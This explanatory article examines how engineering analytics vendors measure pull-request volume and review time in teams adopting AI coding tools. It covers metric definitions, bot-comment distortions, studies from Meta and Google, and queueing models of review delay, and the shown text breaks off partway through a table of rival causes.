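# Pull-Request Volume and Review Time in Teams That Adopt AI: What Engineering Analytics Show

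## Pull requests, code review and the companies that measure them

A pull request (PR) is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the team's shared code. Code-hosting services such as GitHub log each pull request and the time of every step from opening to merging, and a small industry sells software that turns those logs into statistics about engineering teams. Since 2025, companies in this industry, including Faros AI, LinearB, Jellyfish and DX, have published figures on teams that adopted AI coding tools. In the best-known figures, developers merge far more pull requests than before, and pull requests spend far longer in review.

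### From first commit to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop has to fix a rounding error in the checkout. The developer makes a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched, and saves the fix there in one or more steps, called commits. The developer then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the branch into the main code. As GitHub's *About pull requests* explains, the pull request's page shows reviewers a description, the commits, the changed lines and the results of automated checks, which can include tests, trial builds and security scans. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the developer replies or adds commits, which can take several rounds. When the reviewers have approved and the required checks have passed, someone merges the change.

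Approval requirements vary a good deal. Google reviews almost every change before it enters the codebase and requires three permissions. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it, an owner of that part of the codebase accepts it there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language approves the style. Usually one reviewer covers all three. A senior author who already holds the owner's and language permissions needs only a peer's approval, while an intern with the same change has to find an owner who also has the language qualification. Identical changes can therefore wait for different lengths of time solely because of who wrote them.

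After the merge, the company has to deploy the fix before it reaches customers. Deploying means installing the new version on the machines that run the live shop. If the new version breaks something there, the engineers on call open an incident record.

### What review is for

Modern code review descends from the inspections that Michael Fagan formalized at IBM in 1976, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied the lighter, tool-based form at Microsoft. They watched developers review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Comments on readability, dead code and better practice made up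 29%, and the next most common category was comments from reviewers trying to understand what a change did and why.

Comment counts miss some of what review does. Catching one security hole may matter as much as fifty remarks on naming, and a reviewer who learns how the checkout works may leave no comment at all. Still, the programmers' own answers also suggest that understanding the code is the slow part, since 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Google ranks comprehension above catching bugs among the benefits of review because other people will have to read and maintain the code for years.

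*The End of Code Review* (2026) cites the Microsoft findings to support a very different conclusion, that coding agents can serve every goal of review and that human inspection has become the bottleneck. This disagreement affects how to interpret any figure on review time. An extra day of human review is pure delay if agents can do the job, but if Google is right, part of that day goes to making sure a second person understands the code. Timestamps don't show how much of the day was spent on that and how much was delay.

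### What an engineering analytics platform collects

An engineering analytics platform gathers records from code hosting, ticketing and other tools and turns them into team metrics. Gartner, a market research firm, calls these products "developer productivity insight platforms" and lists 38 of them. They rely mostly on telemetry, meaning records that tools produce automatically as people work, rather than on survey answers. For its *AI Productivity Paradox Report 2025*, Faros drew on version control, task tracking, code editors, code-quality scanners, build and release systems, incident records and metadata from HR systems. A platform links these records, so that the checkout fix appears as one ticket, a few commits, a pull request, a deployment and, if something went wrong, an incident.

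AI tools add records of licenses and usage. Jellyfish tracks the share of a company's engineers who hold a license, the share who use a tool in a given week, and the share of merged code that AI helped to write. A company can have many licensed engineers but few who use the tools. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, Harvard economists who work with Jellyfish data, dated each firm's adoption from the day it began using a business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two widely used coding tools. "AI adoption" may therefore mean quite different things in different publications.

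The buyers are mainly people who run engineering departments. They want to know where work gets stuck and, increasingly, whether their spending on AI pays off. According to DX (2026), Gartner identifies the spread of AI coding tools as the main reason the market is growing. LinearB reported in a press release that Gartner puts the market at about $400 million, growing by more than 40% a year.

Four sellers recur in the debate about AI and review:

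- Faros AI connects a large company's engineering systems, from source control to incident tools, and uses the combined records to track productivity and AI spending.
- LinearB sells metrics and benchmarks to mid-sized and large software organizations, along with an AI agent that reviews pull requests.
- Jellyfish combines data from development and project-management tools to show managers where engineering effort goes.
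- DX combines tool records with developers' own survey answers. Atlassian, the maker of the ticketing tool Jira, announced in September 2025 that it would buy DX for about $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian acquires developer productivity startup DX for $1B* (2025). That is more than double Gartner's later estimate for the whole market.

These companies already hold their customers' records, so they can pool them into an industry report at modest extra cost. The report gives existing customers a benchmark and attracts potential ones. Anyone who submits the form on *AI Coding Tools Took Off. Engineering Performance Didn’t*, the download page for Faros' 2025 report, agrees to receive promotional messages. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and few outsiders could assemble records on this scale, but the reports are both research and marketing for products designed to find bottlenecks.

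### AI assistants and AI agents

An AI assistant suggests or edits code while a developer stays in charge of the change. Autocomplete, which proposes the next few lines as someone types, is a familiar example. An AI agent carries out a coding task over many steps and may open the pull request itself. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (an IDE is a code editor), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) distinguish between these tools in open-source projects. They date a project's adoption of agents from its first agent-generated pull request.

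The most quoted figures on AI and review come from a period when "using AI" mostly meant accepting suggestions in an editor. In 2025, Faros grouped Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf together as "AI coding assistants", though it noted that such tools were gaining modes in which they draft pull requests on their own. Most developers in its data used only autocomplete at the time. By August 2026, Jellyfish put autonomous agents' share of pull requests at 48% among its top adopters.

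Jellyfish classifies a pull request as agent-generated if an agent's account opened it or made any of its commits. Work that an agent does through a developer's own account would therefore count as the developer's.

### The DORA metrics

Faros used the DORA metrics, among other measures, to judge whether whole companies deliver software better. DORA is a research program at Google Cloud that has studied software teams for more than a decade. Its 2025 report was based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, according to *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025). *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines five metrics.

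| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to running it in production, the live system |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate repair |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow from an incident |

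DORA groups the first three metrics as throughput and the other two as instability. Older writing often refers to four metrics because DORA added the rework rate only in 2024 (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*).

The list includes neither the number of pull requests nor the time they spend in review. Review is one part of change lead time, and often not the longest. In LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report*, a team in the "good" band spends 3 to 14 hours on review and 16 to 106 hours on deployment. A team near the bottom of the review range and the top of the deployment range could double its review time with little effect on its lead time.

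Harvey also warns that turning a metric into a target encourages people to game it. This applies to pull requests at least as much as to DORA's own measures, since a developer can double the count by splitting every change in two. Harvey's other warning is that blending metrics across teams or whole organizations can mislead, because a mobile app and a mainframe system have little in common. The vendors' reports pool many kinds of teams, so their reliability depends heavily on how analysts adjust for the differences.

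### The "AI productivity paradox"

In July 2025, Faros published a report based on telemetry from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. It reported that developers on teams with high AI adoption merge 98% more pull requests while review time rises by 91%, and that the company as a whole shows no measurable gain. Faros called this rise in individual output without a rise in company-level delivery the "AI productivity paradox". The percentages compare each team's quarters of lowest AI use with its quarters of highest use.

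The phrase echoes the productivity paradox, which Erik Brynjolfsson named in 1993. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American computing capacity had grown a hundredfold over the 1970s and 1980s, yet labor productivity growth had slowed from over 3% a year in the 1960s to roughly 1%. Some economists blamed poor measurement and others wasteful investment. Still others expected a lag of several years while firms learned to use the machines, and the recovery of productivity growth in the 1990s lent that explanation some support.

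The lag explanation could also apply to Faros's data, since widespread use had begun only two or three quarters earlier in most companies. But the comparison is limited, because Solow was talking about a national economy over decades, whereas Faros had at most two years of records from its sample of companies. Even so, Jellyfish also announced "a productivity paradox" when it presented Chen and Stratton's research on AI coding tools.

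Some people who repeated the two percentages dropped a qualifier. Bowley (2025), in *New research shows AI-assisted coding isn’t moving delivery*, wrote that developers using AI merge 98% more pull requests, but Faros's detailed finding concerns developers on teams with high adoption, some of whom may hardly use the tools. Faros itself is imprecise about this and about cause. The cover of its report states that AI assistants "increase developer output", but the report's method consists of correlations and before-and-after comparisons. Faros's *Lab vs. Reality* describes the company's goal more modestly, as finding out whether adoption "is correlated with" changes in the metrics. A team that started a big new product while adopting AI might merge more and review more slowly because of the product. Jellyfish explicitly calls all the comparisons in its August 2026 report correlational.

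More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined agents' pull requests on GitHub and found that the rate of independent review depends on how one classifies a developer who sets an agent to work and then checks its code. Agents' pull requests get independent review more often than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as an author reviewing their own work, and either classification is defensible.

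The 98% and 91% figures, like all such figures, raise two questions: what do they measure, and do they show that AI caused the change?

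## What review-time figures record

In most reports on AI and pull requests, review time is the time between two events logged by the code host. The analytics platform calculates it from their timestamps and does not measure how long reviewers spend reading. Hours that a reviewer spends at lunch, in meetings or at home overnight between the two events count as review time.

### One pull request, many durations

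LinearB, which publishes its formulas, divides the life of a change into four phases (coding, pickup, review and deployment), and cycle time covers all four. Its *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report ‘26* (2026) also splits review time into the periods before and after the first approval.

The last column of the table applies the definitions to an invented pull request. The author makes the first commit on Monday at 10:00 and opens the pull request at 16:00. A colleague leaves the first comment on Tuesday at 11:00 and approves the change on Wednesday at 15:00. The author merges it at 16:00, and the company releases it on Thursday at 10:00.

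| Metric | Start and end in LinearB's usage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding time | First commit to opening of the pull request | 6 hours |
| Pickup time | Opening to first review activity by someone other than the author | 19 hours |
| Approve time | First review activity to first approval | 28 hours |
| Merge time | First approval to merge | 1 hour |
| Review time | First review activity to merge | 29 hours |
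| Deploy time | Merge to release | 18 hours |
| Cycle time | First commit to release | 72 hours |

The pull request was open for 48 hours, with 19 hours of pickup time and 29 hours of review time. If the colleague spent 40 minutes reading the code, that was 1.4% of the time the pull request was open. Every figure in the table could have been the same if the colleague had read for four minutes or four hours.

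Review time may not include the reading. LinearB starts counting review time at the first comment, and people usually read before they comment. If the colleague read from 10:20 to 11:00 on Tuesday and then commented, all 40 minutes count as pickup, when the pull request is supposedly waiting for a reviewer. The 29 hours of "review" would then include no reading except any second look before the approval.

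Other companies define these intervals differently, sometimes under the same name. LinearB's time to merge starts at the first approval, which gives 1 hour here. *PR Cycle Time*, part of the documentation for the open-source analytics tool Apache DevLake, places time to merge between coding and deployment, so it starts when the pull request is opened and comes to 48 hours. GitHub has used the same term for the time from first commit to merge, or 54 hours, according to *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022). That paper also cites a literature review in which only 4 of 139 studies of code review dealt with how long it takes, so researchers had not established standard terms for vendors to use.

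The end point of review can affect the figure as much as the start. In GitKraken's *Cycle Time*, review ends at the last review event instead of the merge. Review in the example therefore takes 28 hours, and the hour between approval and merge belongs to no phase. Some teams let approved changes sit for days until a release window opens, and LinearB would report slow review for such a team where GitKraken would not.

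### When a bot comments first

Suppose that, in the same timeline, an AI review bot comments on Monday at 16:02, two minutes after the author opens the pull request. If that comment counts as the first review activity, pickup time falls from 19 hours to 2 minutes, and review time rises 65%, from 29 hours to 47 hours and 58 minutes. The colleague still reads the pull request on Tuesday, and the author still merges it on Wednesday, 48 hours after opening it. A manager looking at the dashboard could wrongly conclude that the bot had eliminated the wait for reviewers and that the reviewers had become much slower.

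Two minutes is a realistic delay for a reviewing agent's first response, since Atlassian's agent starts as soon as someone creates a pull request. In the open-source projects studied in *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (2026), bots first responded to pull requests after a median of 33.7 minutes and humans after 15.6 hours. Bots came first in 70.1% of the 8,617 discussions where both responded. The study covers bots in general, not only AI reviewers, and projects differed widely. In go-ethereum, software for running the Ethereum blockchain, the median bot response was practically instant and bots came first 96.5% of the time. In chainlink, bots took a median of 11.5 hours and came first in under a third of cases. Counting bot comments as reviews would therefore distort go-ethereum's review-time figures far more than chainlink's.

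Platforms can filter bots out. Appfire's *Time to first comment* describes a setting that ignores comments from authors the customer has excluded, though this works only if someone adds each new bot to the list. LinearB ignores comments from the pull request's own author, but its *Pickup Time Metric* warns that "tool-driven events" may shift the apparent pickup point, depending on what the code host records as review activity.

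A company that buys an AI coding tool may switch on an AI reviewer around the same time, so part of a measured rise in review time could come from the new reviewer's timestamps. Where a source gives both review time and the time from opening to merge, the latter is safer because a bot's comment can't change it.

### Nights, drafts, revisions and tickets

Most of the hours in the example fall outside the working day. If people work from 9:00 to 17:00, the 19 hours of pickup contain 3 working hours and the 29 hours of review contain 13. If the pull request were instead opened on Friday at 16:00 and received its first comment on Monday at 11:00, pickup would grow to 67 hours, even though the reviewer would still have responded within 3 working hours.

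LinearB lets customers leave weekends out of review-time figures. In its help page's example, someone opens a pull request on Friday at 20:00 and a reviewer picks it up on Monday at 08:00, which counts as 12 hours with the setting on. (The full interval is 60 hours, though the page gives 50.) Weeknights still count, since the 12 hours run to midnight on Friday and from midnight on Monday. Swarmia's *How do you treat weekends in metrics* describes a similar option. Anyone who pools data from many customers needs one rule for all of them, or teams that exclude weekends will look faster than teams that don't.

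A developer can open a pull request as a draft, which shows the code to colleagues without yet asking for a review. LinearB counts the draft period as coding time, so using a draft can move hours from pickup to coding. If the author in the example had opened a draft on Monday at 16:00 and marked it ready on Tuesday at 09:00, coding time would be 23 hours instead of 6, and pickup time would be 2 hours instead of 19. If a team starts using drafts more often, its reviewers will therefore seem to have become faster.

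Review time also includes the time the author takes to respond to comments. Suppose the first comment asks for a change, but the author is busy and doesn't upload a new version until Wednesday at 14:00. The colleague approves it an hour later. LinearB's review time is still 29 hours, but the pull request was waiting for its author for 27 of them. A developer who uses AI to keep five pull requests going at once may well take longer to return to each, and this would show up as slow review.

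Meta, the owner of Facebook, keeps these things apart. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, define three measures for the company's "diffs", its word for pull requests:

- TimeInReview is the time a diff spends waiting for review or under review, without the time its author spends reworking it.
- TimeSpent, or "eyeball time", is how long reviewers spend on the diff's review page.
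- WallClock runs from publication until the review closes, usually because a reviewer accepts the diff or the author abandons it.

For the pull request with the 27-hour revision, TimeInReview would be about 20 hours, WallClock 47 hours and TimeSpent 40 minutes. All three are correct, and an AI tool could raise any one of them without raising the others.

Some platforms can also take their timestamps from tickets. LinearB's customers may start coding time when a ticket moves to "In Progress" instead of at the first commit. In the example, if the developer moved the ticket the previous Thursday but wrote nothing until Monday, coding time would be 102 hours instead of 6. Tickets could similarly distort review time. A developer who moves the ticket to "In Review" on Monday at 16:00 and to "Done" at Thursday's 10:00 team meeting would record 66 hours of review, 18 of them after the merge. LinearB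 objects in *Cycle time* that timing work through project-management tools "relies on good data hygiene". LinearB sells an alternative, but the objection is fair, and it is relevant to Faros, which includes task-tracking records in its data.

### Pull requests that skip review or never merge

Some pull requests are merged without a review, and vendors record these differently. LinearB records a review time of zero and counts the whole period up to the approval or merge as pickup. In Typo's *Pickup Time*, a pull request approved or merged without comments has a pickup time of zero. Hivel's *Pickup time* excludes pull requests without comments from the average. Apache DevLake leaves both pickup and review time blank, so it calculates cycle time from time to merge.

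These rules can change the apparent trend. Suppose a team's reviews always take 20 hours, and after adopting AI it starts merging 40% of its pull requests without review. An average that counts those as zeros falls from 20 hours to 12, while an average of actual reviews stays at 20. The first average makes the team look more efficient when it is only reviewing fewer changes. LinearB also counts pull requests merged without review as a separate metric, which readers need to interpret its review times. Zeros can also hide careful work, because a reviewer who studies a change for an hour and approves it without comment is recorded with the same review time as one who approves it unread.

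LinearB's review time excludes pull requests that never merge, because the formula needs a merge timestamp. If a reviewer spends an afternoon on a pull request and then rejects it, the average doesn't include that time. The metric therefore misses more of the review work on AI agents' pull requests, which merge much less often than manual ones in LinearB's data. For this reason, LinearB also publishes an acceptance rate, the share of pull requests that merge within 30 days of opening or of leaving draft status. Meta's WallClock, by contrast, includes abandoned diffs.

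Averaging only the completed pull requests in a recent period tends to understate review time, because the slow ones are still open. Clearing a backlog has the opposite effect. If thirty old pull requests merge in one month, each weeks after it was opened, average review time jumps that month even though reviewers have caught up. LinearB tells customers that cycle time for a past period may keep changing as branches finish or as someone links them correctly. Two readings of the same quarter, taken a month apart, can therefore differ without an error in either.

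### Mean, median and P75

Whether review appears to have slowed can depend on the summary statistic, even with one definition and one set of pull requests. The 75th percentile (P75) is the value that three quarters of cases fall below. In an invented set of nine pull requests with review times of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 20 and 26 hours, the median is the fifth value, 4 hours, and P75 is the seventh, 8 hours.

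| Nine review times, in hours | Mean | Median | P75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 20, 26 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| The four slowest get slower: 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 10, 16, 30, 40 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Only the slowest changes: 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 20, 98 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

In the second row, review time rises by 50%, 0% or 100%, depending on the statistic. In the third, a single neglected pull request doubles the mean but doesn't change the other two statistics. Review times usually have a long tail like this one, so a percentage change is hard to interpret if you don't know which statistic it refers to.

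LinearB uses the 75th percentile (P75) for its benchmarks because extreme values affect it less. Meta (2022) also chose P75 as its target, because engineers whose slowest quarter of diffs took longer to review were less satisfied with code review, and a median doesn't show how slow that quarter is. The choice of percentile also affects comparisons between AI and human work. In LinearB's data, agents' pull requests are 3.4 times as large as unassisted ones at the median but only 1.9 times as large at P75.

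The order of averaging also matters. In *State of code review 2024* (2024), Graphite, which sells a code review tool, took each developer's median first and then compared companies by size, so a developer with 50 pull requests counts as much as one with 500. If an analyst pools all pull requests instead, the heaviest users of AI can dominate the result because they open the most.

Unlike the phase times of a single pull request, percentiles for each phase don't add up to the percentile for cycle time. LinearB's "fair" band ends at 23 hours for coding, 16 for pickup, 24 for review and 277 for deployment. These limits total 340 hours, but the "fair" band for cycle time ends at 161, presumably because teams that are slow in one phase are often not slow in the next. The limits for approve time and review time are also inconsistent. Approve time is by definition part of review time, so it can't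 be longer for any pull request, yet the "good" band is 10 to 22 hours for approve time and 3 to 14 for review time. The two rows therefore can't be based on the same pull requests, and a team that compares itself with both is using two different populations. Perhaps pull requests that merge without any approval count as zeros in the review row and are left out of the approve row.

### Elapsed time against active time

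A few large companies log enough of their engineers' work to estimate active time. In *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*, Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) tried to identify reviews at Google that had turned into conflicts, using tool logs and a survey that 1,317 developers answered. One of their measures was active reviewing time, the total time all reviewers spent viewing, commenting on or working on a change, including time in documentation and other tools. Another was "shepherding time", the time the author spent actively working on the change between requesting review and merging.

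| Google, 2020 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active reviewing time | 14 seconds | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Active shepherding time | 2 seconds | 13 minutes | 112 minutes |

*Modern Code Review*, a 2018 study of code review at Google, drew on logs from 9 million reviewed changes, 12 interviews and a survey of 44 people. It found that the entire review process took a median of just under 4 hours. Authors waited a median of less than an hour for first feedback on small changes and about 5 hours on very large ones. The 4-hour median is about 60 times the 4-minute median for reading. This ratio is rough because the two medians come from different studies and may not describe the same changes, but even a very large error would leave elapsed time a poor measure of reading time. The shepherding figures show that, at the median, the author did about three times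 as much active work during review as all the reviewers together.

Active time is also an estimate, and it depends on what is logged. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes the Google system behind such figures. The system collects actions such as clicks from dozens of tools and groups them into a session if they happen on the same day, concern the same change and are within 10 minutes of each other. As a check, 25 engineers kept a diary for a day. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement between diaries and logs was 0.81 for reviewing, close to the 0.84 for email and better than the 0.69 for coding. But when the team began to log when engineers switched to or away from the review tool, measured reviewing time rose by about 2 hours per engineer per week, even though engineers were not reviewing more. Both Google studies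 also leave out in-person conversations.

Meta has observed how its different measures respond to the same change. In late 2024, Maddila and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested AI fix. In the first version, both authors and reviewers saw the fixes, and many reviewers felt obliged to check them.

| Change with AI fixes, compared with none | Reviewers saw the fixes | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
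|---|---|---|
| TimeSpent | +6.7% | +1.24% |
| TimeInReview | +5.5% | +0.42% |
| WallClock | +3.0% | +0.26% |

TimeSpent and TimeInReview rose significantly in the first trial, but the 3.0% rise in WallClock could have been chance (p = 0.095). None of the changes in the second trial was significant. A company that tracked only WallClock, the time from publication to close, might have missed that the tool was making extra work for its reviewers.

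Elapsed time can also fall while effort stays about the same. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes trials in which Meta changed how it assigns reviewers. TimeInReview fell by 11.6%, but the time reviewers spent looking at diffs didn't change significantly, so the saving was in waiting rather than effort. Together with the first experiment, in which effort rose with only a weak signal on the longest measure, these trials are the best evidence that elapsed time can't stand in for effort.

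Different measures of elapsed time can also give different results for the same changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) covers more than 535,000 diffs handled by RADAR, an automated review system. Their median review wall time was 35% lower than for human-reviewed diffs, and their median time to close was reported as "over 330%" lower, although a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, an issue of DX's newsletter, reads that figure as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of roughly 70%. On that reading, the reduction in time to close was about twice the reduction in review wall time. The comparison was not an experiment, and RADAR takes on changes that it rates as lower risk, which people might also have reviewed quickly.

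### What a fuller measure of review would need

The easiest way for vendors to improve review-time figures is to use timestamps that platforms already hold. They could report separately how long pull requests wait for a human reviewer, how long they wait for their authors, and how long they sit after approval, with bot activity listed separately. They should also report the share of pull requests that merge without review and the share that never merge. Reporting both the median and P75 would show whether most reviews changed or only the slow ones, and grouping pull requests by size would keep readers from blaming reviewers for delays caused by larger changes.

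Measuring effort requires new data because a timer on the review page misses work done elsewhere. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight review activities by how much time each takes, from 1 for the most to 8 for the least. Running the code locally or otherwise trying it out had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written pull requests and 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written ones. These ranks don't measure hours, and they rely on people's recollections. If they are roughly right, Meta's TimeSpent would undercount the kind of checking that ranked higher for AI-written code. Google's logs, which include command-line tools, should catch more of it.

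More active time doesn't necessarily mean better review either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked practitioners' eyes as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a large language model (LLM). Participants who reported reviewing the labelled code more carefully did look at it for longer, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as on unlabelled code. The study concludes that their review was no more thorough. Jump length is a crude proxy, since someone who stares at one line to work out what it does is also being thorough. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that longer reviews are more careful. Meta uses eyeball time more modestly, to guard against rubber-stamping. A collapse in eyeball time as reviews get faster is a reason to investigate.

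Quality has to be measured by what happens after the merge, such as how often the team reverts a change or has to repair an incident it caused. Houck reports that Meta reverts RADAR's diffs about a third as often as others and that they cause production incidents one-fiftieth as often, but RADAR selects safer changes, so it should have a better record regardless of how well it reviews them. A fair test would compare changes of similar size and risk, and count the defects that reviewers caught before the merge as well as the ones they missed.

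Review also spreads understanding of the code and, Houck adds, teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think. To measure these effects, a company would have to ask its engineers. One question might be whether anyone besides the author could repair the checkout code if it broke.

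## Why waiting can grow faster than the number of pull requests

A pull request spends most of its open time waiting. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts that if a team opens 20% more pull requests, the wait for each one may hardly change or may grow several times over, depending on how much spare time the reviewers had before the increase.

### Little's law

Little's law connects three averages:

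average number of pull requests open = arrival rate × average time each stays open

Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, describe a student who gets 50 emails a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered on average. The student therefore takes an average of three days to answer an email. In the same way, a team that opens 40 pull requests a week and typically has 60 open keeps each one open for an average of a week and a half. The team can calculate this without timing individual reviews.

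The law holds for any number of reviewers, any order of work and any mix of quick and slow reviews. It requires a steady state, so it can mislead for a team whose backlog grows every week. Data can't refute it because it is a theorem, but it is useful for checking what a pair of published percentages implies. If pull requests double and each stays open twice as long, four times as many are open at once. Faros's increases of 98% and 91% would imply 3.8 times as many if both described the same pull requests in a steady state.

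### A team that can review 50 pull requests a week

Little's law doesn't explain why the time rises. For that we need a model of the reviewers, and the simplest one treats the team as a single reviewer who takes pull requests in order. They arrive at random moments, and some take much longer to review than others. The average time from opening to the end of review is then

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

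Suppose a team can review 50 pull requests a week and works 40 hours.

| Arrivals per week | Capacity in use | Average time open | In working hours | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 0.03 week | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 48% | 0.04 week | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 week | 4 | 4 |
| 46 | 92% | 0.25 week | 10 | 11.5 |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 week | 20 | 24 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 week | 40 | 49 |

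When arrivals rise 15%, from 40 to 46, the average time becomes two and a half times as long. At 48 arrivals, 20% more than 40, it is five times as long. Reviewing takes 48 minutes per pull request in every row, so only the wait grows, from 3 hours and 12 minutes at 40 arrivals to 19 hours and 12 minutes at 48.

How much waiting grows depends on the team's spare review capacity. At 40 arrivals a week, the team has room for ten more reviews, so if eight pull requests land on a Tuesday afternoon, it soon catches up. At 48, it has room for only two more, and the next group arrives before the team has cleared the last one. A team that goes from 20 arrivals to 24 also has 20% more work, but its average review time rises by only 15%. Two teams could therefore see the same percentage increase in pull requests from AI and report very different changes in review time.

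When more than 50 pull requests arrive each week, the queue grows without limit, so there is no long-run average wait. If 80 arrive each week, 30 are left over, and after a 13-week quarter the team has about 390 more open than at the start. If the number merged doubles from 40 to 80 a week and stays there, then either review capacity rose too, or people skipped some reviews or did them less thoroughly.

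The formula also shows roughly how much capacity must have risen. To handle 80 pull requests a week at the old average of 0.1 week, the team needs a capacity of 90 a week. Even if the average time doubles to 0.2 week, it needs 85, which is 70% more than it had. So when pull requests and review time both double at a company, pull requests take longer to get through review, but the company reviews far more of them.

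He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the company's reviewers handled roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, partly by approving without comment.

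### When some reviews take much longer than others

Averages of review effort can hide another source of delay. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the wait before anyone starts work is the product of three factors:

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average job length

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² is the variance of job lengths divided by the square of their average. In the simple model c² is 1, so the middle factor is also 1. At 96% of capacity the first factor is 24, and 24 times 48 minutes is the 19 hours and 12 minutes above.

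The main example compares work done by hand with work that AI drafts and people check. By hand, a job takes an hour on average and varies little (c² = 0.10). With AI, checking takes half an hour, but 15% of jobs contain an error that slips through and comes back as rework. The average time per job falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25. With one job arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. People spend 15% less time per job, but jobs wait 29% longer on average. Once more than about 0.76 jobs arrive per hour, the time saved outweighs the added variation and AI shortens the wait.

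Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers for illustration, and their model assumes that the same people do the work, check it and repair it. But the general point also applies to pull requests, where a few sprawling changes can delay many small ones even if the average change has become easier to review.

### Where the model is unrealistic

Real reviewers don't take pull requests in the order they arrive. If they choose without regard to how long each review will take, the order changes the spread of waiting times but not the average. A team that reviews urgent fixes at once and leaves the rest until Friday can have a falling median wait and a rising P75. If the team reviews the quickest pull requests first, the average wait falls too.

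Reviewers also work in batches. If a reviewer checks for pull requests only at 9:00 and 14:00, one opened at 9:30 waits four and a half hours, no matter how short the queue is. On a team with plenty of slack, these habits probably affect pickup time more than volume does.

The most serious problem is the assumption that review capacity is fixed, since people hurry when work piles up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 42% more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13% felt it less often. Similarly, 47% more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% did so less often.

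Bartolucci and Vivo show that hurrying can be rational. Checking one draft delays everything behind it, so the longer the queue, the riskier a draft has to look before it is worth checking. In one of their calculations, the threshold for checking rises from an 11% chance of an error to 33% as risky drafts become more common. Waiting times would then grow less than the simple formula predicts, but more errors would get through.

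Capacity can also grow if people spend more of their week on review. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, found that pull requests and code review took up only about 5% of the working week, which seems to leave a lot of room. But not everyone can review everything. If only two people may approve changes to the payment code, their available time limits how many of those changes can get through, even if teammates have time to spare. It is also unclear how much capacity AI reviewers add. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

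Finally, authors respond to the queue. One developer told Newman and colleagues that they could produce five pull requests a day, but that handling feedback and restarting builds held them back. For all these reasons, the model's exact multiples are of little use as forecasts. Its more robust prediction is that added volume lengthens waits most where reviewers were already near capacity, which could be tested with records of individual teams.

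### Amdahl's law

Even if review didn't slow down at all, faster coding would speed up the whole process by less than it speeds up coding. Under Amdahl's law (1967), speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part took. In *Time Warp*, coding took about 11% of the working week. If AI made coding ten times as fast, the same work would take 89% + 1.1% = 90.1% of the time, a speedup of about 1.11. Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, describe this effect at Microsoft, where they see only modest end-to-end gains from even a tenfold improvement in coding. The result depends heavily on what counts as coding, and *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites estimates from 11% to more than 60% of working time. The calculation also assumes that the other steps take as long as before, which is optimistic if faster coding lengthens the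 queue for review.

### Rival causes and the traces they should leave

Reviews could take longer because the queue is longer, because AI changes the pull requests themselves, or because the company changes its rules or tools around the time it adopts AI. Each of these causes should show up differently in the records.

| Possible cause | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| More pull requests per reviewer | Longer pickup time, even for small changes |
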